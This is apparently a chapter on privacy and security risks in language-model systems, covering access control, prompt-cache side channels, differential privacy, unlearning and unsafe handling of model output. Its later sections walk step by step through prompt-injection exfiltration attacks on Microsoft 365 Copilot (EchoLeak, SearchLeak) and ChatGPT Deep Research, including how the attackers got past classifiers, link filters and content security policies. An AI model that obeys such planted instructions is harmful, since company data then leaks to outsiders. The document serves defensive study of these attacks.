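Even a perfect check only enforces the permissions that people have set. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, shows employees only what they are already allowed to see, but security experts told Fortune that this can be a great deal (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). A file that someone shared with the whole company by mistake may go unnoticed for years, until an employee asks a simple question and the assistant finds it. In such a case the retrieval software is working as designed, and the company has to correct its permissions.

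Copilot has also failed to apply a restriction that a company had set correctly. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Drafts and Sent folders despite labels that should have excluded them, a problem first noticed on 21 January 2026. Microsoft blamed a code error and said nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This was less serious than a leak to another person, but the labels still failed to keep the emails from the assistant.

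### Memory shared between users

Some assistants store facts from one conversation to use in later ones. If Alice privately tells an assistant about her illness, the assistant might retrieve that fact while talking to Bob. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system must check the permissions of everyone in an interaction, because checking only the person who asks would let restricted text reach the others.

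Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, turns this into a rule. The software labels each stored fact with its audience A, the people present when the assistant learned it. If V is the set of people present now, the fact may enter the context only if

V ⊆ A

which means that everyone present now must belong to the original audience. Bob's private conversation can therefore use a fact from a group chat that included Bob, but not one that Alice shared privately. A summary that combines several facts gets only the people common to all their audiences. If the software cannot tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

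In tests on 10,000 artificial conversation histories, retrieval without the rule put forbidden facts into 82% of contexts. With the rule, none of 200,000 contexts contained one. The rule guarantees this if the software identifies everyone correctly and checks every route into the context, so the effect on usefulness is the more informative result. The share of relevant, permitted facts among the top five results rose by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts no longer took up places. A forged sender address could still defeat the rule.

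### Timing clues from a shared cache

A cache can reveal information about a prompt even if none of its text enters another user's context. A service computes intermediate values for each token in a prompt. It may keep these values for a while and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same tokens, which lets the model begin its answer sooner. If customers share the cache, an unusually fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

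Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested commercial services for this:

1. A "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counts as one token.
2. An "attacker" account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. It requests only one token of output, so the response time mostly reflects how long the service took to process the prompt.
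3. The researchers also time entirely new random prompts, which cannot benefit from the cache.
4. They compare 250 timings of each kind and report caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

In September and October 2024, researchers found caching at eight of 17 providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into lists of numbers. Its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

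The audit could detect a known prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown one token by token. They could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, and matching stops at the first wrong token. Sending a guess also caches it, which makes repeated measurements unreliable. They suggest that forms with blanks for personal details may be easier targets. This seems plausible if a blank comes early and a long standard text follows it, because a correct guess would then match thousands of tokens, while a wrong one would match only those before the blank.

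Even when a provider separates its customers' caches, an intermediary can bring the problem back. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many providers, in November and December 2025. By default, OpenRouter sent requests under its own account, so each provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one customer. The tests detected cache hits from response times and, where available, the provider's count of tokens read from the cache.

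| Provider | Separate accounts, direct | Separate OpenRouter users, default | Separate OpenRouter users with their own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing found from timing | No sharing found |
| Groq | No sharing found | Cache use in all responses that reported it | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cache use in 4.8% of responses | No sharing found |

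The OpenAI result is below the 50% threshold that Fahey had set for detecting caching this way, but it still suggests some sharing, because two random prompts would almost never match by chance. Fahey also says the 2025 audit showed that attackers can reconstruct prompts token by token, but Gu and colleagues say they could not do this. In both studies, the leak comes from the software that serves the model, since the same model with separate caches would reveal nothing about other customers' prompts.

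### Keeping data apart before the model runs

Operators can prevent most of these leaks by controlling what enters the context. Passwords and access keys belong in the program that uses them. If a customer asks about order 123, the model can request a lookup, and the program can log in to the database and return only that order. The program must also check that the customer is allowed to see it. Arceo and Narsing warn that tools often run with the assistant's permissions, which may be much broader than the user's. They also recommend checking the user's rights again at each turn, because a long conversation may still contain documents that the user has lost the right to see.

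The search store needs the same protection as the original documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an attacker can turn the stored lists of numbers back into most of the text. Liu and colleagues also describe a study in which deleted entries could still be recovered until someone rebuilt the search index.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep much of the speed gained from caching, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. A company that serves many customers through one account with a provider needs to arrange this separation itself. Fahey suggests that gateways send the provider an identifier for each user, so the provider can keep their caches separate.

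### When an outsider has planted text in a permitted document

Permission checks do not stop a document from misleading the model. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to look up the latest salaries and include them in its reply. A payroll employee asks the assistant to answer the email. Every check passes, because the employee may see both the invoice and the salaries. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that an attacker without special privileges can plant such instructions to make a model carry out unauthorised operations. Arceo and Narsing's injection tests do not cover this case, since they measured only whether users could retrieve documents they had no right to see.

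The salaries leak if the assistant sends the reply, or if its output contains a link or image that carries them to the attacker. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, June 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed company files and login codes.

The model contributes to such a leak by following the supplier's instruction, and the software contributes by giving the model the supplier's text, the salaries and a way to send them out. The company could have the assistant process outside emails without access to internal files. It could also restrict the assistant's reply to text that every recipient, including the supplier, is allowed to see. This second measure would keep the salaries out of the reply, but it would not stop a leak through a malicious link in an internal summary, because the attacker who receives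 the data is not on the list of recipients.

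## How much leakage can be prevented, and at what cost?

Permission checks can keep a document out of the wrong person's context, but they don't affect what a model learned in training. To stop the mail assistant from repeating customers' details, the company can clean the letters before training, add noise during training, or filter and edit the finished model. Only adding noise gives a mathematical guarantee, but so far it has made language models considerably less accurate.

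### Cleaning the data before training

A model cannot memorise a record that is not in its training data, so the company can delete account numbers from the training letters and have software look them up, under access control, when a customer asks. Detection programs can find names, addresses and numbers and replace them with placeholders. Account numbers are among the easier items to find because they have a fixed format, but a detector that finds 99% of 200,000 account numbers still leaves 2,000 in the data. The missed numbers would tend to be irregular, such as those with a typing error or a line break in the middle.

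Details without a fixed format are harder to find. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) call simple anonymisation insufficient in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, citing several studies. In one, Xin and colleagues (2024) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal data failed to protect 74% of the information in a collection of medical questions.

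Removing duplicates from the training data (deduplication) reduces memorisation because models mostly memorise repeated text. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. In 2021, Lee and colleagues reported that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised text about a tenth as often, and needed no more training to reach the same accuracy. Few privacy measures require so little extra training or sacrifice so little accuracy. At the mail company, every reply in a long exchange may duplicate text by quoting all the earlier messages.

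Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, point out that even after deduplication, a model may memorise text that occurs only once. Deduplication also misses facts that recur in different text. If a customer writes fifty different letters and puts the same account number in each, deduplication removes none of them, and the model has fifty chances to learn the number.

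### A limit on the influence of one record

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Private training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition compares the probabilities of those models with and without the record. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard version. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

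P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^κ · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + τ

where M is the training procedure, κ the privacy loss and τ a small failure term. (Papers usually write these two as ε and δ, symbols that evasion research uses for the perturbation budget and the change to an input.)

With a privacy loss of 2, including a record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the failure term. That term has to be very small, because a value of one in a million would permit a procedure that picks one record at random from a million and publishes it in full. Developers therefore usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the private data again.

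The standard training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. One step works as follows:

1. Pick a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve noise to every number in the sum, and divide by the batch size B.
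5. Move the parameters a small step against the result, and update the total privacy loss.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

(1/B) · (c₁g₁ + … + c_B g_B + σC·z)

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i, cᵢ is the smaller of 1 and C/‖gᵢ‖, and z is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose C is 1. A routine letter with a gradient of length 0.8 keeps it, while a letter with a strange account number and a gradient of length 20 has its gradient multiplied by 0.05. No letter can move the sum by more than 1, and the noise helps to hide a movement of that size.

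Each training step can reveal a little more, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest accounting method adds the losses, so 100,000 steps with a loss of 0.00002 each would give a total of 2. Accounting software calculates a tighter total and also takes into account that a record is in only a few batches and that the attacker does not know which.

The noise is a particular problem for large models because it affects every parameter. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, the noise has a length of about 19,000 times C, while the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000 times C. Training can still work because much of the noise cancels out over many steps. Larger batches help because they increase the sum of the gradients but not the noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), a Google blog post, therefore recommends a much smaller model and a much larger batch than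 would be used in ordinary training.

### What the guarantee means for membership inference

Take any membership test and any record, and let S be the set of models for which the test returns "member". The test's false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a model trained without the record falls in S. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the same probability for a model trained with the record. The definition then gives

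TPR ≤ e^κ · FPR + τ

With a privacy loss of 2, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.74% of members, plus the tiny failure term. At the same false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of the training-set members of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At the 0.74% limit, the insurer's test of a million people would give about seven correct accusations and 999 false ones.

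The limit applies to every possible test, including those not yet invented, and holds even if the attacker knows all the model's parameters. It also protects outliers as much as typical patients, whereas a low average success rate for an attack does not show that outliers are protected.

The protection weakens quickly as the privacy loss rises, because the loss is an exponent. At a loss of 8, e^κ is about 3,000, and the definition no longer rules out a test that finds nearly every member with 0.1% false positives. Known attacks may be much less accurate than that, so training with a loss of 8 can still be worthwhile, but the evidence that it protects members comes mainly from experiments.

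### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it had trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a privacy loss of at most 2.0 and a failure term of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens and compares training on that sequence with training on a blank in its place.

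Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch. The training collection has 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. If Google sampled evenly from the whole collection, each sequence appeared in only about four batches.

Sinha and colleagues ran the standard extraction test on a Gemma model trained with differential privacy, using about a million samples from its training data. The model reproduced none of them, either exactly or to within 10% of the original. Every other Gemma model they compared was trained without differential privacy and reproduced some training text.

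Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the samples probably occurred only once in the training data, and that models almost never memorise such text. They instead tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma 2 2B had similar training data to VaultGemma but twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%.

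These results do not contradict the guarantee, which treats repeated sequences as separate records. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and made no matched comparison with unseen passages, so the model may have produced some of the text without having memorised it. That is very unlikely for one of their examples, the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is a long string of seemingly random characters. Their objection to Google's test is fair, but the test still has some value, since the same procedure found memorised text in the other Gemma models.

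Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people, one of them an employee of a London council. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation. A common name combined with a real employer's web address can easily match someone by chance.

The guarantee came at a high cost in quality, as three of the tests in Google's technical report show:

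| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. The general-knowledge result still suggests that private training reduces factual knowledge. The training algorithm treats a fact that appears in one document the same way as a secret that does, so limiting the secret's influence also limits the fact's.

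Private models may state more falsehoods as well as leave facts out. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were not in its original training data. They then asked it to write articles on those 124 topics. An automated checker marked 37.7% of the claims as correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with a privacy loss of 16 and 31.6% with a loss of 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so private training cancelled most or all of the benefit.

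These differences are small, and the difference between ordinary training and a loss of 16 was not clearly significant on the AI topics. But human graders also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Among pretrained models, VaultGemma was less factually accurate than the Gemma models trained without differential privacy.

Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, which makes the model more likely to choose a wrong one. The private models often did well on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who checked only perplexity could miss the additional errors.

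No larger language model with fully private pretraining seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but the only private pretraining it mentions is VaultGemma's. Private fine-tuning protects only the data used for fine-tuning. That may be enough for the mail company, which uses its customers' letters at that stage, although the original model could still leak other people's data.

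A company that never publishes its model may also be using more protection than it needs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP-SGD defends against attackers who have the parameters, while users of a typical service see only its answers. It proposes adding noise during text generation, calibrated to how much an ensemble of models disagrees. This seems reasonable for a hosted assistant, but a company that publishes its model, or fears that someone will steal it, needs a guarantee that covers the parameters.

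### Why protecting a sequence does not protect a person

VaultGemma's privacy loss of 2 applies to a single sequence. If a person appears in k sequences, the total loss can reach 2k. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible detection rate of a test for whether the person's data was used in training is 0.74% with one sequence, 5.5% with two and about 40% with three. With four, the guarantee no longer rules out a nearly perfect test. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far smaller.

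Differential privacy is also less meaningful when the training data contains copies of a document, because several sequences then contain the same private text. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Deduplication reduces the number of such sequences.

Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They add that user-level protection, which treats everything from one person as a single record, is better when the developer knows which data belong to whom.

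The mail company does know this, so it could group the letters by customer and clip each customer's combined gradient. Fifty letters from one customer would then have no more influence than one. But grouping leaves fewer records, which makes the noise more harmful, and it will never be perfect, because a customer's letter may describe her husband's illness while his own letters are in another group. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, also lists related records and multiple contributions by one user among the difficulties of privacy accounting for text.

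### Filtering the output

A filter leaves the model unchanged and blocks memorised text as the model produces it. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues tested this filter with a famous function from the video game Quake. When they gave Copilot the original opening lines, it stopped before completing the function. When they put a comment sign in front of each line, or gave the variables French names, it wrote out the entire function in the same altered style.

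Ippolito and colleagues also built a stricter filter, MemFree. Before the model outputs a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a run of words or symbols on a list from the training data, and if so, picks another token. This prevents exact copies of everything on the list, but the models still produced near copies, with misspellings, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". In tests without any filter, counting near copies as well as exact ones up to doubled measured memorisation. The threshold for a near copy was somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers warn that people might not always agree with it.

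The filter can miss private data. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues listed only runs of ten tokens that occur more than once in the training data. This list took 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte collection, while a list of all ten-token runs would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The shorter list would omit an account number that appears only once. Even with the full list, an account number of eight tokens could get through if the model changed the words around it, because the filter matches only runs of ten tokens.

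The company could instead block anything in the format of an account number, but a user might then ask for the digits as words. A filter that blocks only real account numbers would create another leak. An attacker could ask the assistant to repeat one candidate after another, and learn from each blocked reply that the candidate was in the training data.

### Removing records from a finished model

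Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, gives the GDPR's right to be forgotten as one reason for doing this. Ideally, nobody could distinguish the result from a model that had never been trained on those records. Many methods train the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while trying to preserve its other answers.

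The model may then stop producing the text but still hold the information. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had been meant to remove. The models then answered questions about other removed facts that were not in the retraining data with 88% of their original accuracy. Traces of the removed data can also remain readable in a model's internal signals.

Ordinary compression can also restore unlearned information. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. The share rose to 83% when the researchers rounded each parameter to four bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding can erase the small changes made by unlearning. If unlearning changes a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33, for example, both values round to 0.3.

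Checking that a record is gone is also difficult. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) calls reliable evaluation an open question and describes pitfalls in the usual approach, which applies membership inference to the removed records. For example, a method might push the loss on a deleted letter far above the loss on letters that were never in the training data. A simple loss test would then classify the deleted letter as never having been in the training data, but its unusually high loss would show that someone had tried to remove it.

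Ribero describes a statistical test for whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. An auditor could use it to compare a model after unlearning some data with one retrained without that data. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, reports that the test found violations of a differential-privacy claim with a few thousand samples, where an earlier tool could need millions. Nachez also reports that Google had not yet validated the test for unlearning on large language models. Even if the test finds no difference, one may still exist.

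The mail company has a more dependable option if it keeps the original model and the training letters. When a customer asks it to erase her data, it can delete her letters and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. This costs much less than repeating the pretraining, and the company could process many requests together. It also has to delete the old fine-tuned model and any backups.

### When a defence against evasion increases leakage

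Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal found that methods for hardening image classifiers increased an attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 4.5 times. A likely reason is that adversarial training fits the network to a neighbourhood around each training image, which can widen the difference between its behaviour on those images and on new ones. They measured average advantage, so the result does not show how many training images an attacker could identify at a very low false-positive rate.

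*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) found a related conflict for model inversion, which reconstructs the typical face that a recognition network associates with a person. The paper studied defences that supposedly work by making a network depend less on its training images. Across 18 networks, those that leaked less were also easier to fool with tiny changes to an image. Leakage could be predicted from a network's accuracy on unaltered images and on images altered to fool it, within several limits on the size of the change. These accuracies explained about 93% of the variation in leakage. However, the formula used has five fitted numbers, and such a formula can easily match 18 cases fairly well, so the paper's experiment is more convincing than this correlation.

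Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered a photograph of one person until the network identified it as another person, then trained the network to give that second name. To keep the network accurate, they also trained it on unaltered photographs with the correct names. Training on the altered photographs teaches the network to use the same non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated with their relabelled images. Since people cannot see these features, an attacker who reconstructs them does not get a recognisable face. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, five of them this way. A separate network recognised the right person in 84% of the faces reconstructed from the ordinary networks, but in only 6.5% of those from the other five.

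The added vulnerability to evasion may matter little in practice. In Torp and colleagues' comparison of existing defences, every network, including the undefended ones, had a robust accuracy of almost zero at the usual budget of 8/255. The differences appeared at budgets of 0.0025 and below, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. An operator who wants a robust face-recognition system faces a harder choice, but Torp and colleagues did not test how much more an adversarially trained network would leak.

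The title of Torp and colleagues' paper also claims more than model inversion can show. In another experiment, they gave the training photographs random names, and a network memorised 99.6% of them. Model inversion could not reconstruct the faces, and they take this as evidence that memorisation does not cause exposure. But the network named only 0.1% of new photographs correctly, so anyone who knew which name a photograph had been given could tell almost perfectly whether it was in the training data.

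## How does model output harm the software that receives it?

A reply that contains no private data can still do damage if other software acts on it. A model's output is a sequence of characters, and its effect depends on the program that receives it. A chat window displays "rm report.txt" as text, while a Linux shell runs it as a command and deletes the file. Browsers treat some characters as markup, a Python interpreter treats them as code, and a program that downloads files treats them as an address to contact.

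Anyone whose text reached the model may have shaped its output. Attackers usually manipulate output through prompt injection, but Google notes that they can also do it by poisoning the training data or by evasion.

### Three conditions for serious harm

An attack through model output requires an outsider who can influence the output, a component that interprets it, and privileges worth abusing. The mail system has all three. Anyone can email the assistant, the web page interprets replies as markup, and a script on that page can do whatever the logged-in employee can do. Displaying replies as plain text would stop the page from interpreting them as markup. Limiting privileges matters just as much. If an assistant's code ran in an empty container with no network connection, an attacker could still run code but would gain very little.

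*When Prompts Go Rogue*, by the security company JFrog, makes a similar distinction. It calls an injection "isolated" if the model is not connected to anything that can act, and "integrated" if the output leads to commands or decisions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, has a different list of three conditions for data theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The two lists overlap, because private data is one kind of privilege and an interpreter often provides the way out, for example when a browser loads an image from an address that the model wrote. Willison's list doesn't cover an attacker who wants to take over a server rather than steal its data.

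OWASP warns that the damage also grows when an application gives the model more privileges than its users have, because a user can then ask the model to do things the user isn't allowed to do.

### Harm without an attacker

Model output can cause harm by accident, without an attacker, if software interprets it as code and runs it with enough privileges to do damage. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant how web pages show pop-up messages. A good answer includes a short example script, and a page that treats replies as markup will run it. The model answered correctly, so a better model would not have prevented this.

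OWASP describes a chatbot whose replies go unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions. One reply causes the extension to shut down for maintenance. In another OWASP scenario, a user asks for a database query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. In Google's example, a business asks for a promotional email and gets one with a link to malware.

Google attributes some accidental actions to variation in a model's replies, since even the spacing and order of examples in a prompt can change what the model does. Rare mistakes matter more when nobody reviews the output. An application that runs 10,000 model-written commands a day will encounter a one-in-a-million mistake about once every hundred days.

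### Code interpreters and shells

The most direct route to serious harm is an application that runs code written by a model. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, explains this with a website that solves mathematical problems:

1. A user types a problem in ordinary language.
2. The website passes it to a language model, which writes a program to solve it.
3. The website runs the program on its own server.
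4. The user receives the result.

Developers have the model write a program for the server to run because a program calculates more reliably than a language model does. But a user can type something other than a mathematical problem, and the server will run whatever program the model writes in response. The guide suggests that an attacker could make the server encrypt a connected database or return the database's contents. Security researchers call this remote code execution, because someone without an account on the server can choose what it runs.

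LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, had this flaw in its mathematics chain (CVE-2023-29374). Vanna.AI, a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language, had a similar one (CVE-2024-5565). Vanna.AI had the model write code to chart the results and then ran that code. JFrog reports that Tong Liu, a security researcher, found the Vanna.AI flaw independently and that it received a second number, CVE-2024-5826.

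Some flaws are harder to recognise because the application does not appear to run programs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Langroid, another framework (CVE-2025-46725). Langroid's document assistant asked the model for a query plan, and one field of the plan could contain a calculation on a table. Langroid passed this field, which a developer might well have thought of as data, to a function that evaluates expressions, so an attacker who influenced the plan could run commands on the host.

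vLLM, software that runs language models on a server, had a flaw in the part that reads a model's requests to use tools (CVE-2025-9141). Many applications depend on such a parser without their developers having written or examined it. A developer who carefully avoids running model-written code may therefore still be exposed through the software underneath.

### Data that turns back into objects

Programs often save their internal objects as text (serialisation) and rebuild them later (deserialisation). Rebuilding is risky because the saved text can determine which kind of object the program creates and with what settings. If an attacker can write part of the text, the program may create an object that its developer never intended to load.

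LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key, "lc". According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, two of LangChain's saving functions did not escape ordinary data containing the same key, which would have marked the key as plain content. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the advisory on GitHub, explains that LangChain then treated the data as one of its own objects when loading it, and gives the extraction of secrets as the result. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fixed the flaw in December 2025.

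Model output becomes dangerous here if an application converts part of a reply into structured data, saves it with one of these functions and loads it again. The text needs only the "lc" key in the right structure and does not have to contain code. An ordinary sentence that mentions "lc" is harmless because LangChain saves it as a string.

Many deserialisation flaws in AI software are unrelated to model output. Ma and colleagues describe one in Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running models, where a malicious model file could run code as the library loaded it (CVE-2024-11394). This happens before the model produces any output, so checking the output would not prevent it.

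### Browsers, and servers that fetch addresses

If a model writes JavaScript and a web page inserts it unchanged, the browser runs it with that page's permissions. This is cross-site scripting, an old problem on websites that display text from strangers. In the mail system, such a script could read the messages on the employee's screen or send new ones from the employee's account.

A page that blocks scripts can still leak data through images and links. Browsers load images automatically by sending each image's address to a server. If the address contains a customer's account number, the server's owner can read the number in a log, even if no image exists there. Links can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024, in which a phishing email caused the assistant to retrieve data from the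 user's inbox and hide it in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

Servers also fetch addresses, for example to show a preview of a linked page. In server-side request forgery, an attacker chooses the address and the server sends the request. This helps the attacker because the server may be able to reach internal machines that outsiders cannot, or other software may trust it. The flaw can exist without a model writing the address, as in LiteLLM, a gateway to many language models, where the caller could supply it directly (CVE-2024-6587). In the two best-documented attacks on Copilot, the model wrote the address, the browser passed it on, and one of Microsoft's servers made the final request.

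### EchoLeak, from email to image request

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the route and the safeguard that failed at each point:

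1. **The email arrives.** It contains only text, so ordinary mail security has little to object to. Microsoft had a safeguard classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot. The researchers wrote theirs as if for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. **Copilot retrieves it.** The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The email was long and had sections on common office topics, so at least one section was likely to resemble the question. Copilot put this outsider's text into the same context as internal files.
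3. **The model writes an address.** Following the email, it selects sensitive text from the context and adds it to the address of a server that the attacker controls. No safeguard stopped an outside email from directing the use of internal data.
4. **The link filter misses the address.** Copilot's software removed links to outside websites from replies. Markdown, the notation that Copilot uses for formatting, has several ways of writing a link, and the filter did not recognise all of them.
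5. **The browser requests an image.** The same gap in the filter applied to images, so the employee no longer had to click.
6. **A permitted service passes the request on.** The page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

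The email also included a request that its reader not refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

The first three of the six failures concern what reached the model and what the model did with it, while the other three concern the software that handled the reply. If Copilot had displayed its replies as plain text, the employee might have seen a strange address containing company data, but nothing would have sent the data to the attacker. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies EchoLeak as a flaw in which software fails to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. Microsoft's description in that record is "AI command injection", which instead names the cause on the input side.

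The term "zero-click" is accurate, but the email took effect only when the employee asked Copilot something that led Copilot to retrieve it. Ravia reports that this happened for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. The researchers did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked and had to rely on a fairly simple layout.

Ravia argues that EchoLeak is a new type of flaw, an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He adds that existing public safeguards do not stop it. That claim deserves some caution because Aim was selling its own safeguards. The description of the attack route is more reliable, because Microsoft accepted the report and changed its service.

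Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a deployed AI system. Researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Willison had already seen attacks of this type on a dozen products. EchoLeak's novelty seems to be that it didn't need the click that the 2024 attack on Copilot required. Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and the details became public on 11 June.

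### The same product a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published a second way to get data out of Copilot, through the version that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three flaws that work only in combination (CVE-2026-42824).

The attack starts with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address that contains a search query. Copilot treats the query as an instruction and carries it out as soon as the page opens. The query could tell Copilot to look up an email and put its subject line, which might contain a login code, into the address of an image. The victim has to click the link, but filters that look for suspicious sites are unlikely to block it because the domain belongs to Microsoft.

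Microsoft's software wrapped each finished Copilot reply so that the browser would display any markup as text. However, Copilot shows its replies piece by piece as the model generates them, and the browser rendered any markup until the wrapping was added at the end. By then, the browser had already requested the image.

The request still had to get past the browser's content security policy, which allowed images from Bing. To search for pictures similar to a given one, Bing fetches that picture from whatever address it receives. Bing's server therefore contacted the attacker's server, and the browser's policy did not apply to that request.

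EchoLeak and SearchLeak each depended on a Microsoft service that was on a list of permitted sites and would fetch any address. Whoever adds a site to such a list is probably thinking of the images stored there, but the entry also permits everything else the site will do on request, which may change whenever its owner adds a feature. Removing the Teams service from the list would have stopped the final version of EchoLeak but left the route through Bing open.

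Model output can also leak data without going through the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can read a user's Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages, put them in a web address and visit it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, so a company that monitors its employees' browsers and its own network might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper mentions no known victims.

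### How many applications run what a model writes?

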